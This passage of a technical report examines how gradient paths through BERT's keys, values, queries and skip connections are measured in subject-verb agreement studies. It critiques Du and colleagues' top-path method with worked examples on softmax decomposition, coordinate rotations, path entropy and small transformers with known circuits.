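Only the differences between the attention scores in a row affect the output. Chen and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the reason, which is that the softmax returns the same weights when the same amount is added to every score.

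The key gradients in a head also add up to zero across the sentence, because each one is the gradient of its attention score multiplied by q/√64, and q is the same for every word in the row. The value gradients are all positive multiples of g, so they don't cancel, and in the last layer they add up to g.

With more than two words, the losses spread out. Take the earlier example of three positions with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave weights of about 0.67 for "albums", 0.24 for "band" and 0.09 for a third word. Let their values be +1, −1 and 0, again with g = 1. The output is then 0.42, and the gradients of the three attention scores are:

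- "albums": +0.39
- "band": −0.35
- the third word: −0.04

The third word has a negative gradient even though its value is neutral about grammatical number. Any attention it gains must come from the other two words, whose values on average favour "have".

This makes key gradients at attractors hard to interpret. Suppose the value of "band" were also 0, so that "albums" was the only word with information about number. The gradient of the attention score for "band" would still be −0.16, almost half as strong as before. We would therefore expect a clear negative key gradient at "band" if its value pushed BERT towards "has", but also if it had no such effect and only competed with "albums" for attention. We can separate these cases using the value vectors, since g · v(j) at "band" is negative in the first and zero in the second.

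### Routes in the earlier layers

The formulas so far cover attention from only the mask position. In layers 1 to 5 of the six-layer BERT, all 14 positions can attend to "albums" and then affect the prediction through later layers, so the key and value gradients at "albums" are sums over these 14 positions. Each position has its own attention weights, output and g.

For values, each reader contributes its own g, multiplied by its attention weight on "albums". A word that many positions attend to can therefore build up a large gradient. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink and link it to the way many language models concentrate attention on the first token. So a large value gradient in an early layer may come from many positions that each attend to the word a little, not necessarily from a direct connection to the mask.

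The key gradient is a similar sum, but the sign of each term depends on whether the word's value is better or worse than the current attention output at the position attending to it. If more attention to "albums" would help at one position and hurt at another, the two terms can cancel.

The query and skip routes at "albums" are open in these layers too, because a later layer can still read that position.

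### What the last layer rules out

This stops being true in layer 6, the last layer, because no later layer can move information from "albums" to the mask position. Only attention moves information between positions, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes in its summary of the architecture, and the score uses only the final representation at the mask. The skip and query routes out of "albums" in layer 6 lead only to the final representation at "albums", so the gradient on both is exactly zero. The key and value routes can still reach the mask position and affect the score.

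The same argument applies to every position except the mask itself, which can also attend to its own key and value:

| Position | Open routes in layers 1 to 5 | Open routes in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| "albums", "band" and all other tokens | Key, value, query, skip | Key, value |
| Mask | Key, value, query, skip | Key, value, query, skip |

Only 14 of the 196 attention weights in each last-layer head, those in the mask's row, affect the score.

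*InAttention* (Eisner, 2024) comes closest to stating this constraint, in an argument about saving memory. Eisner notes that a causal language model predicts the next word from only the final position of the last layer, so that layer needs to compute attention only for that position, and its other attention pairs "add nothing". The paper doesn't discuss gradients or separate routes, but those pairs can be removed for the same reason that the other positions' query routes have zero gradient.

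Any influence still at the subject's position when it reaches BERT's last layer has to leave through attention. This would also be true with random weights, or for a comma instead of the subject. The two BERT papers present it as something they observed, and neither discussion mentions that it is unavoidable. Du and colleagues report in their main text that the top path from the subject goes entirely through self-attention in the last layer. Lu and colleagues describe the subject's influence as travelling along skip connections and then entering an attention head in the last layer.

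Du and colleagues also compare the subject with the average over all tokens, for which skip connections dominate in every layer, including the last. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to nouns. But the average includes the mask, the only position whose gradient can pass through the skip connection in the last layer, so all of that layer's skip gradient must come from the mask. For every other token, noun or not, the gradient in the last layer can only pass through attention.

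Two of their observations are still informative. One is that the subject's influence stays on skip connections through the first five layers, although it could have crossed to the mask or to another word in any of them. The other is how the gradient divides between the key and the value in the last layer, where both routes are open and the architecture does not determine which share will be larger.

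## When the strongest path differs from the total influence

When a representation branches into key, value, query and skip connection, Du and colleagues treat the branch that the top gradient path takes as the most important one. A different branch can have the largest total gradient. The total is also an imperfect measure of influence, as we saw with saturated attention. Unlike the top path, though, it doesn't depend on how we write out the arithmetic inside a route.

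The calculations in this section are original to this report. Most use made-up attention heads small enough to check by hand, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in BERT.

### Two ways to write the softmax

In the earlier example of a head with two nouns, "albums" has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value of +1, "band" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of −1, and the query is 2. The total gradient at "albums" is 0.84 through the key and 0.7 through the value, so the key route is stronger.

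Suppose the program treats the softmax as a single step. The attention score of "albums" then affects the output by two paths, one through each attention weight:

- through the weight on "albums": 2 × 0.21 × 1 = 0.42
- through the weight on "band": 2 × (−0.21) × (−1) = 0.42

The 2 is the query, and 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the rate at which attention weight moves from one noun to the other. The two paths have a weight of 0.42 each, which adds up to 0.84. The value route has a single path of 0.7, so it contains the strongest path even though its total is smaller.

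Now suppose the program computes the exponentials, their sum and the divisions as separate steps. The exponential for "albums" now goes into its own division and also into the sum, which gives three paths:

- straight to the weight on "albums": 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.40
- through the sum to the weight on "albums": 2 × (−0.49) × 1 = −0.98
- through the sum to the weight on "band": 2 × (−0.21) × (−1) = 0.42

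These also add up to 0.84, but the strongest is now 1.40, twice the value path, so the key has the strongest path. The head itself hasn't changed. When the softmax is one step, its derivative already combines the 0.7 with the −0.49, but separate steps let the search follow the 0.7 alone. If we instead merged the whole head into one step, the top key path would be 0.84, the same as the total.

The gap grows as attention becomes more concentrated:

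| Weight on "albums" | Value route | Key route, total gradient | Top key path, softmax as one step | Top key path, softmax in separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The last column is always twice the value column. Both path weights are proportional to the attention weight, so their ratio is constant and the key path is stronger at every level of attention. At a weight of 0.99, the top key path is about 50 times the total key gradient, because a path of 1.98 and another of −1.96 almost cancel. The search therefore doesn't detect saturation at all.

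Programmers write the softmax either as several operations or as one. *3.3 Softmax Regression Implementation*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses an exponential, a sum and a division. MyGrad, a Python library for computing gradients, defines the softmax as one operation with its own backward rule. It first subtracts the largest score from all the scores to keep the exponentials from overflowing. If that subtraction were a separate step in the graph, it would add paths that cancel exactly. "Albums" has the largest score in this head, so its most negative key path would go from −0.98 to −1.40 while its total gradient stayed at 0.84.

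Du and colleagues don't specify which version of the softmax they used. They list addition, multiplication and the exponential as examples of basic operations, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they used separate steps. They released the code for their experiments and library, but it has not been checked for this report. If it uses separate steps, some of the strength they find in the keys may come from the division inside the softmax.

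### Rotating the keys and queries

In BERT, the dot product behind each attention score is a sum of 64 products. A gradient path goes through only one of them, so the strongest path depends on how the sum divides into terms.

Suppose a head has queries and keys of two numbers each and doesn't divide the attention score by the square root of their length. One number in the representation of "albums" feeds the key with weights (1, 0), and the query is (2, 0). The paths from that number to the attention score have weights 1 × 2 = 2 and 0 × 0 = 0. Rotating the keys and queries by 45 degrees changes the key weights to (0.71, 0.71) and the query to (1.41, 1.41), so each path has a weight of 1. The sum is still 2, but the strongest path is half as strong as before.

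Rotating the query and key vectors by the same angle leaves every dot product unchanged, so the attention weights and the model's predictions don't change. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that we can apply any invertible matrix to a head's keys, provided we undo it in the queries. *Architecture Before the Formula* gives the same result with bias terms, which BERT has.

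The top path's weight can also grow with this wider freedom. One permitted change turns the key weights into (1, 1) and the query into (12, −10). The two paths then have weights of 12 and −10, which still add up to 2. We could make the top path's weight as large as we liked by choosing other matrices.

If the head with two nouns had 64 key coordinates and used only one, a rotation could spread the key's effect evenly over all 64. With the softmax in separate steps, the top key path would then drop from 1.40 to about 0.02. The value path would still be 0.7, making it the strongest by a wide margin.

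*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible change to a head's values also leaves the attention output the same if the output matrix undoes it. We can therefore identify only the product of the value and output matrices from the head's behavior. Changing the value coordinates also affects key paths, because each key path runs through an attention weight and then through one entry of a value vector.

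The skip connection has no such freedom of its own. Van Nierop points out that skip connections force all layers to share one set of coordinates, while each head can use its own coordinates internally. For the six-layer BERT, his formula gives 393,216 independent ways to change the weights inside the heads without affecting any prediction.

Newer models often use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a word's position. As *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, this limits the free rotations of queries and keys to separate rotations within pairs of coordinates. The 45-degree rotation above would still be allowed. BERT adds position information at the start, so it doesn't have this limit.

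BERT's released weights give it a well-defined top path, but two copies of BERT that produce the same output for every sentence could still have different top paths. Such copies arise in practice. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that some compression methods rescale or rotate a model's internal coordinates without changing what it computes.

Kim tested how this affects a different measurement, the size of the gradients at a model's weights. In one experiment, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions. Kim used the gradients to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each version, and the two sets differed in four heads. After the removal, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing between two labels.

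Kim mainly rescales a head's query and key weights in opposite directions, like the doubling and halving in the previous section. This wouldn't affect gradient paths, since each path from a key to an attention score contains one key weight and one query entry, whose scaling factors cancel. Rotations do affect gradient paths. Neither change affects the total gradient at the representation, because both happen entirely inside the head.

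### One skip edge against thousands of attention paths

The skip connection carries each number forward on a single edge with a derivative of 1. Attention divides the influence among 8 heads and 64 coordinates in each. For one number at the mask position, we can count the paths to the same number in the sum of the old representation and the attention output:

| Route | Number of paths within one layer |
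|---|---|
| Skip | 1 |
| Value | 512 |
| Key | 491,520 |
| Query | 6,881,280 |

There are 8 × 64 = 512 value paths. Each key path goes through one of the 512 key coordinates, takes one of 15 routes through the softmax (when the softmax is split into separate steps, with 14 positions), and then goes through one of 64 value coordinates. Each query path also goes through one of the 14 attention scores.

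Suppose the skip route is a single path with a weight of 1, and the value route has the same total weight spread evenly over 512 paths. Each value path then has a weight of about 0.002, so the strongest path is the skip connection, which appears to be 512 times as strong as the value route. Even if the value route had a total weight of 100, each of its paths would have a weight of only about 0.2, and the strongest path would still be the skip connection.

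This effect compounds over the layers. A path from "albums" to the mask has to go through attention at least once. Each further use of attention multiplies the path's weight by another small number, while staying on the skip connection multiplies it by 1 (apart from the normalisation that follows either way). So we should expect the top path to use attention once and skip connections otherwise, even in a model where most of the total influence goes through attention several times. A top path that stays on the skip connections for most layers is therefore only weak evidence that most of the influence does too.

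Real heads spread their influence unevenly, and a few large weights could carry most of it. Du and colleagues' path entropy could show this. It is the sum of −p log p over all paths, where p is a path's share of the total absolute weight. The entropy is 0 for a single path and about 6.2 for 512 equal paths. But they used it to compare tasks of different difficulty and don't report it separately for the four routes.

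Path entropy also depends on whether the program computes the softmax in one step or several. For the key of "albums" in the head with two nouns, it is 0.69 with one step and 1.00 with separate steps. The paper suggests tracking the strongest k paths instead of only the first, which would help show whether one path stands out. This would still miss influence spread over thousands of weak paths.

Totals can also mislead. For ordinary gradients, Du and colleagues sum 512 derivatives, which gives the effect of raising all 512 numbers of a representation by the same small amount. This effect is exactly zero through the skip connection in every layer, because the normalisation that follows subtracts the mean and so removes anything added equally to all 512 numbers. The skip route would therefore appear to have no influence, whatever BERT had learned, even though its top path could be strong. The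 length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives) avoids this cancellation and stays the same when the coordinates inside the heads are rotated.

### Positive paths at an attractor

The choice between the most positive path and the largest absolute one matters most for words that count against the correct verb. In the head with two nouns, more attention to "band" lowers the agreement score. When the softmax is split into separate steps, the three paths from the key of "band" have weights of −0.60, +0.18 and −0.42, which add up to −0.84.

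| | "albums" | "band" |
|---|---|---|
| Key route, total gradient | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Most positive key path | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| Largest key path in absolute terms | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Value path | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The most positive path at "band" goes through the value (0.30 against 0.18), but the largest absolute path goes through the key (0.60 against 0.30). The total gradient also favours the key. Under the paper's main definition, the value would therefore count as the main route for this attractor, even though the word's key has nearly three times as much effect as its value.

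The rule also affects how the two nouns compare. Their total key gradients are equal in size, as they must be when a head attends to only two words. The key of "albums" looks almost eight times as strong as the key of "band" when measured by the most positive path, and a little more than twice as strong when measured by the largest absolute path.

The two rules probably differ less in BERT than in this example. Each key here has only one number, so each path's sign is fixed. In BERT, 512 numbers feed each key through weights of both signs, so almost any strong negative path should have a positive counterpart of similar size that starts from another number. The printed definition and the absolute version could then give much the same results, but Du and colleagues don't report both.

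### Comparing words along the same route

Comparing the same route at different words avoids many of these problems. For example, the value routes at "albums" and "band" have the same number of paths and use the same matrices.

Within one head of the last layer, this comparison is exact. The value paths from two words to the score share the same value weights and later steps and differ only in the attention weight. If the mask position gives "albums" a weight of 0.7 and "band" a weight of 0.3, the top value path from "albums" is 7/3 times as strong as the one from "band", in any coordinates and with either version of the softmax. The total gradients have the same ratio.

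Comparisons between key paths are less reliable because they depend on how the code computes the softmax. When the softmax is split into separate steps, the largest absolute key paths are 1.40 at the subject, "albums", and 0.60 at the attractor, "band". When it is a single step, both are 0.42. Rotating the keys and queries doesn't change the comparison if we use absolute weights, because it affects both words equally.

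The choice of value coordinates can even reverse which of two words has the stronger path. Suppose two words have the same attention weight, and their values are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The agreement score rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Before we multiply by the factors that the two words share, the strongest key path is 1 for the first word and 0.6 for the second. If we rotate the values by 45 degrees to line up the score's direction with one coordinate, the strongest paths become 1 and 1.2. The second word now has the stronger path, although the head still computes the same thing.

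Comparisons over all 8 heads have a further weakness. The search takes the strongest path in any head, so a rotation that weakens the paths in one head can shift the result to another head, which may attend to different words.

A method that adds up all the paths still needs a rule for comparing them. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace credit for a prediction back through the keys, queries and values of each head. They chose equal weights of one third for these three branches rather than measuring them, but report that their results are stable when they vary such choices. In their test against a known circuit in GPT-2 small, they rank the earlier heads that feed a single branch. This kind of ranking depends less on the rule, because multiplying a whole branch by a constant doesn't change the order within it.

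Kim's approach suggests a way to test the comparisons in BERT. We could apply one random rotation to the keys and queries of each head and another to its values and output matrix. We would then check that the agreement scores stay the same and search for the top paths again. Since the original experiments took about 10 CPU-hours, ten rotated copies would take around 100. If the subject's key path stayed stronger than the attractor's in nearly all of them, the difference would be unlikely to come from the coordinates. We would also need to run the search with both versions of the softmax, because rotations don't test whether that choice affects the result.

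## Tests on small transformers with a known solution

Rotating the coordinates can show whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong. To check whether the top gradient path is the right route, we need a model whose right route we already know. Du and colleagues tried to get one by training a very small transformer on an artificial task.

### Does the first number come back?

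The model reads ten numbers between 1 and 20 and answers whether the first one appears again. In a shortened example, the answer is yes for 1, 4, 6, 1 and no for 3, 4, 6, 2. The first number recurs at most once, so a "yes" depends on one other token. Du and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences and trained a transformer with one layer, two heads and vectors of 16 numbers until it reached 100% accuracy on the validation set.

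They reasoned that the model has to compare the first number with all the others, which attention does by comparing a query with keys. They therefore predicted that the top gradient path would go through the query at the first token and through the key at the other tokens, and that it would be especially strong at the key of the repeated number.

They report that all three predictions came true. Their chart shows high gradient flow through the first token's query, and the highest flow at any token is through the key of the repeated number. They call this strong evidence that the method reflects how important each component is. They don't give the chart's values in the text or report a comparison with an untrained model.

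That comparison matters because the architecture may account for part of the pattern. In a one-layer model, if the classifier reads only the first position, which the paper doesn't specify, then the query and skip gradients of every other token are exactly zero, even with random weights. The repeated number could then influence the output only through its key and value. In that case, the informative results would be that the query carried more influence than the skip connection at the first token, and that the key carried more than the value at the repeated one. The first result is fairly impressive because the skip connection has the advantage of carrying its influence on a single edge.

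*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) uses gradients to find which location most affects the decisions of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, then perturbs that location to see whether the decision changes. In the attention-based network, the decision changed only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, compared with about 3.5 times or more in the other networks. Some of what the gradients highlighted in the attention-based network therefore came from its design.

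### Other solutions to the same task

Du and colleagues inferred the right answer from the task without inspecting the trained weights. But Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found in *Counting in Small Transformers*, using a closely related task, that a transformer can compare tokens without using keys or queries. Their one-layer models had to count how often each token occurs in a sequence, so A, B, D, D, B, B should give 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. A model that can do this can also tell whether the first token recurs, because a recurring token has a count of at least 2.

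They identified two solutions. In the first, attention compares the tokens, and the feed-forward block only reads off the result. One trained model of this kind reached 99.9% accuracy using two hidden units in its feed-forward block and an extra marker token at the start of the sequence. In the second, attention just mixes all the tokens, and the feed-forward block extracts the right count using roughly one hidden unit for each of the 32 possible tokens.

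The second solution works even if the attention weights are the same for every input. One such model gave each token a weight of about 0.16 on itself and 0.09 on each of the others, and was 100% accurate. It had no keys or queries, so all information about the tokens went through the mixing step and the skip connection. When a model was large enough for both solutions, Behrens and colleagues could not tell which one it had learned, or whether it had combined them.

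Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, give a similar warning. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". Models with at least 97% accuracy usually did not attend to the last bracket still open, although that is the natural strategy to expect. Their attention patterns varied widely, and Wen and colleagues prove that even equal attention to every position can be enough to solve the task. They studied attention patterns, not gradients, but their result undermines inferring how a model solves a task from what the task requires.

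Du and colleagues may still be right about their own model. They could have checked this by replacing the first token's query, or the repeated token's key, with one from another sequence and seeing whether the model's answer changed.

### Setting the weights by hand

We can avoid the problem by choosing the weights ourselves. The examples here are original to this report and leave out normalisation.

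Suppose a single head attends from the first position and gives a score of 5 to every position with the same number, including itself, and 0 to the rest. The query matrix multiplies the entry for each number by 5, and the key matrix copies it. The value is 0 at the first position and 1 everywhere else. If the first number recurs, the two matching positions each get a weight of 0.49 and the output is 0.51. If it doesn't, the first position gets a weight of 0.94 and the output is 0.06, so a threshold between the two outputs gives the right answer.

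In this head, we know that the query and key carry the identity of the number, while the value only marks whether a position is the first. For a sequence with a repeat, and with the softmax as one step, the gradients are:

| Route | Total gradient | Top gradient path |
|---|---|---|
| Query of the first number | −0.06 | 1.25 |
| Key of the repeated number | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Value of the repeated number | 0.49 | 0.49 |

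The total gradient through the query is close to zero because a stronger query raises both matching scores equally, and the two effects nearly cancel. But the query still matters, because replacing it with the query for a number that isn't in the sequence would spread attention evenly and raise the output from 0.51 to 0.90. Here the top gradient path reflects the query's importance better than the total gradient does, and it gives the pattern that Du and colleagues predicted.

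The same task can also be solved without any influence passing through the keys or queries. Setting the query matrix to zero gives every position a weight of 0.1 and makes every key and query gradient exactly zero. The values carry the numbers' identities, and the skip connection adds the identity of the first number. The entry for that number is then 1.2 if it occurs twice and 1.1 if it occurs once, and a feed-forward unit for each number can tell these apart. The repeated number acts through its value, and the first number acts mainly through the skip connection. Running the search on both models would show whether it can distinguish two mechanisms that give identical answers.

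A harder test would be a task that needs attention but depends on the values, such as whether the third number is above 10. The keys only have to mark the third position, which is the same for every sequence, while the value carries the number. A trained head might put a weight of 0.99 on that position, so small changes in its key would hardly matter. Yet in the earlier head with two nouns, the top key path was twice as strong as the value path at the same weight when the softmax was split into separate steps. A method that favoured keys in this way would have passed the repeated-number test, because the key was the expected answer.

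### Models built around a known circuit

Researchers have since built larger sets of models with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. *InterpBench* (2024) trains 85 transformers to follow circuits taken from such programs. A circuit is the set of network parts that do a task, together with the connections between them. *InterpBench* also includes one model trained on a simplified version of a GPT-2 circuit, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

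Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained their own model to follow a known circuit for this kind of sentence and used it to compare attribution methods. Each method scores the connections in the network. A method's result is the chance that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Method | Result |
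|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections (five versions) | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 |
| Matching what one component writes to what another reads | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components (two versions) | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching of connections | 0.28 |

Attribution patching uses total gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value on another input. These results therefore give some support to total gradients, at least for finding connections. But exact activation patching did much worse than the estimate, and worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately. The second reason can't explain the gap, since attribution patching also treats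 connections separately. One model with a known circuit is probably not enough to rank the methods reliably.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same benchmark and reports that combining methods and removing components with unstable effects worked particularly well. The task scored entries on how well the selected parts reproduced the full model's behaviour, a measure that does not require a known circuit. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also uses the benchmark and includes a comparison with known attention heads.

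Mueller and colleagues did not test top gradient paths, and they report one number for all connections, with no separate result for keys or values. The known circuits in InterpBench are made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Compiled models like those from Tracr are more promising for comparing the four routes, because we can inspect the program behind the weights.

### Measuring how far the gradient spreads

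The top gradient path may carry only a small part of the gradient, even if it takes the right route. Du and colleagues measure how widely the gradient spreads using path entropy, the sum of −p log p over all paths, where p is a path's share of the gradient. For n paths, the entropy reaches its maximum of log n when all paths are equally strong.

Backpropagation can compute this without listing the paths if each node stores a pair of numbers. An edge with derivative w gets the pair ⟨|w|, |w| log |w|⟩, and the two semiring operations become:

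- ⟨a, b⟩ ⊕ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨a + c, b + d⟩
- ⟨a, b⟩ ⊗ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩

The second rule works because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. If g is the weight of a path, the first number at the end is Z, the sum of |g| over all paths, and the second is T, the sum of |g| log |g|. Each path's share is |g|/Z, so the entropy is log Z − T/Z. *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (2023) uses the same pairs, with probabilities in place of absolute derivatives.

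For the small function from earlier, the two paths from y have weights of 2 and −1 at x = 3 and y = 1. Their pairs, ⟨2, 1.39⟩ and ⟨1, 0⟩, add up to ⟨3, 1.39⟩. The entropy is log 3 − 1.39/3 = 0.64, slightly below the maximum of 0.69 for two paths. At x = 2, the weights are 1 and −1, so the total gradient is zero, but the entropy reaches its maximum because it depends on the sizes of the weights and not their signs.

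Du and colleagues first confirmed that entropy rises with sentence length in BERT, which they expected because longer sentences have more paths. They also trained simple feed-forward networks on four random numbers between 0 and 1, where the label depends only on whether the first is above 0.5. Entropy rose with the width of the network and was consistently higher for the first number than for the three irrelevant ones. But the task was equally simple at every width, so higher entropy can reflect more available paths rather than more paths required by the task.

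### Entropy and difficulty

Their main prediction was that harder tasks would have higher entropy, because a model would need more paths to solve them. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers with four heads and vectors of 64 numbers on several kinds of task. The inputs were sequences of 36 numbers. In some tasks, the model had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sequence contains a certain set of numbers or whether two neighbours are equal. In others, it had to sort sequences into classes by how many 1s they contain.

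They measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the same model. In practice, they trained the model on more and more of the data and added up its losses on each segment. A task that the model learns from a few examples has a short description length.

Du and colleagues report that the prediction failed. As difficulty rose, entropy seemed to fall among the yes-or-no tasks, but to fall and then rise again among the counting tasks. They speculate that a model can solve very easy tasks without concentrating its gradient, has to concentrate it for somewhat harder ones, and needs more of the network for the hardest. This would fit the fall and rise, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it on new tasks. They also excluded runs with a validation accuracy of 90% or less, which may have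 removed some of the hardest cases.

They then looked for a similar relationship in BERT, using 1,000 agreement sentences split evenly between those with one, two, three and four attractors. Because longer sentences have higher entropy anyway, they grouped the sentences by length into 10-token ranges from 10 to 50 tokens. Within each group, entropy had almost no correlation with the number of attractors.

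They note that the number of attractors may be a poor measure of difficulty. They also averaged the entropy over every token in the sentence, which could have hidden a change at only the subject or the attractors. So the result doesn't show that BERT uses the same paths whether a sentence has one attractor or four.

We also can't tell from the entropy whether a single path is a good summary. If one path carries half of the absolute weight and 512 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 3.81, the same as for about 45 equal paths. But the strongest path has a share of 50% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

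The strongest path's share of the absolute weight would be more useful. Du and colleagues could calculate it by dividing the absolute value of the top path's weight by Z, and their program already computes both numbers. Lu and colleagues gave a similar figure for their LSTM, but Du and colleagues don't report one for BERT, so we can't tell whether the strongest path from "albums" carries half of the absolute weight or a tiny fraction of it.

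## What the paths show for subjects and attractors in BERT

Two groups have traced gradients through the same BERT model, with six layers and eight heads, as it chose between verb forms. Lu and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2021, and Du and colleagues presented theirs at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2023. Both studies are early, and the model was small even then. Both found that the strongest route from the subject follows the skip connections and enters attention in the last layer, but only Du and colleagues separate keys from values.

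### The strongest paths from the two nouns

Du and colleagues took 1,000 sentences, each with at least one attractor, from the Wikipedia set that Linzen and his co-authors collected. They used spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, to find the subject and the attractors. They dropped every sentence in which BERT splits one of these nouns into several tokens, which left 670.

This filter removed a third of the sentences. It favours frequent nouns, which are usually single tokens, and probably also sentences with few attractors, because each extra noun might be split. For example, if BERT split 18% of nouns, about 67% of the sentences with one attractor would remain, but only 45% of those with three.

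For each remaining sentence, they masked the verb and took the gradient of the agreement score. In each layer, they found the strongest path through the key, value, query and skip connection for the subject, the attractors and all tokens, then averaged the results over the sentences.

For subjects, the skip connection had the strongest path in the first five layers. In the last layer, all of the gradient went through attention, with 76% going through the keys. The trend was similar for attractors, whose gradient in the last layer also went entirely through attention and mostly through the keys. The paths from attractors were weaker than those from subjects, especially through the keys.

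Du and colleagues speculate that the key paths are strong, and stronger for subjects than for attractors, because BERT has to weight these nouns properly to get the verb right. They did not test this by changing the keys. They also don't report how often BERT chose the correct verb, so we can't tell whether the keys matter more when it succeeds than when it fails.

The difference in strength between subjects and attractors may just reflect how much attention each gets. Within one head of the last layer, the strongest value paths from two words differ only in their attention weights. If the paths from both nouns use the same head, a stronger value path from the subject means that the mask attends more to the subject. That would fit the speculation about weighting. But it could be checked from the attention weights without a path search, and Du and colleagues don't report those weights.

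Two other details could affect this comparison. For sentences with several attractors, the paper doesn't specify whether the attractor figure is their average or the strongest among them. An average would tend to be lower because attention is divided among several nouns. The paper's main definition also picks the most positive path, which for an attractor is not the path that most strongly favours the wrong verb.

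### What the 76% could be a share of

The search measures one path per route, so 76% can't be the keys' share of the whole gradient. It could mean at least three things:

- Du and colleagues averaged the strongest path through each route over all sentences, then divided the average for keys by the sum of the averages.
- They calculated the keys' share in each sentence, then averaged the shares.
- They counted the sentences in which the strongest path of all went through the key.

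These can give very different numbers. Suppose there are only two sentences. In one, the strongest key path has a weight of 9 and the strongest value path a weight of 1. In the other, the weights are 1 and 2. Dividing the averages gives the keys 77%, averaging the shares gives 62%, and counting sentences gives 50%. (This example and the other worked examples in this section are original to this report.)

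The paper doesn't specify how it calculated the 76%. Its chart shows averages over the sentences, so the figure seems less likely to come from counting sentences. If it comes from dividing the averages, with the query left out, the strongest key path was on average about 3.2 times as strong as the strongest value path.

Whichever calculation it was, "most of the gradient" is misleading because it suggests a fixed total divided among the routes. Total gradients do add up across routes, although some may be negative, but the weights of the strongest paths don't add up to a meaningful total. In the earlier head with two nouns, when "albums" had an attention weight of 0.99 and the softmax was split into separate steps, the strongest paths through its key and value had weights of 1.98 and 0.99. The key's share of these two weights is 67%, but its share of the two total gradients is only about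 4%.

The 76% also depends on how the code is written and on the model's internal coordinates. With an attention weight of 0.7, the key's share of the two strongest paths in that head is 67% if the code computes the softmax in separate steps and 38% if it computes it in one step.

A high share for the key can come from the content of the value. Suppose we double only the number entry in the representation of "albums", which doubles its value from 1 to 2 and leaves the key, the query and the attention weights unchanged. The value path keeps its weight of 0.7, because it measures how the output responds to a change in the value, which doesn't depend on the value's size. The key path doubles from 1.40 to 2.80, because shifting attention towards "albums" now brings in twice as much. The key's share therefore rises from 67% to 80%.

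So the 76% could partly reflect a strong singular or plural signal in the subject's value. Attention to the subject would still be important, as Du and colleagues suggest. But it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT relies on the key instead of the value, because the key path's strength would depend on what the value contains.

### The comparison with all tokens

When Du and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the skip connection carried the most influence in every layer, and the rest was divided more evenly between keys and values. They conclude that the pattern they found for subjects and attractors is specific to nouns.

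In the last layer, though, the skip connection leads only because of the mask. In the first five layers it leads for subjects too, so the leading path there doesn't distinguish subjects from attractors.

One position can outweigh all the others because a single skip path can be much stronger than a single attention path. For example, a value path that goes through an entry of 0.1 in the value matrix, an attention weight of 0.3 and an entry of 0.1 in the output matrix has a weight of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003 by the point where attention and the skip connection join. The skip path's weight at that point is 1. Averaging the skip paths over 14 positions, 13 of which contribute nothing, still gives about 0.07, more than 20 times the weight of the value path.

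Du and colleagues also leave unclear how they weighted the tokens. Their chart's caption describes an average across tokens, but their general rule for combining several nodes takes only the strongest path. Applied to a whole sentence, that rule would leave just one token's path, which in the last layer would probably be the mask's skip path. Their released code should show which rule they used, but under either one the mask alone could produce the skip connection's lead.

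The split between keys and values is a better basis for comparison, because every token in the last layer can use both routes. The key's lead over the value was larger at the subject than for all tokens together. This difference was not inevitable, and it is the main finding left from the last layer.

It doesn't show that nouns are special, however, because the group of all tokens includes the mask, punctuation and the markers at the two ends of the text, any of which could differ from ordinary words. To support the claim about nouns, Du and colleagues would need to give the same split for verbs, adjectives and function words, and for nouns that are neither subjects nor attractors, such as "article" in the example sentence. If "article" had the same split as "albums", the result would be about nouns and have little to do with agreement.

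### How influence patterns work

Lu and colleagues had already traced the subject's influence through this BERT with a different method, and Du and colleagues note that the two studies agree. Lu and colleagues look for influence patterns, which are lists of nodes that start at a word and end at the score. A pattern covers every path that visits its nodes in order, whatever other nodes the path visits in between. For example, a pattern might have three nodes: "albums", the position of "albums" after layer 3, and the score. It covers all the paths from "albums" to the score that are at the position of "albums" after layer 3.

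The influence of a pattern is the sum of the weights of all the paths it covers. We can calculate it without listing those paths by multiplying the total gradients from each node in the pattern to the next. Lu and colleagues average this product over points on the line from the mask token's vector to the word's vector. They start from the mask token because they regard it as a word with no information.

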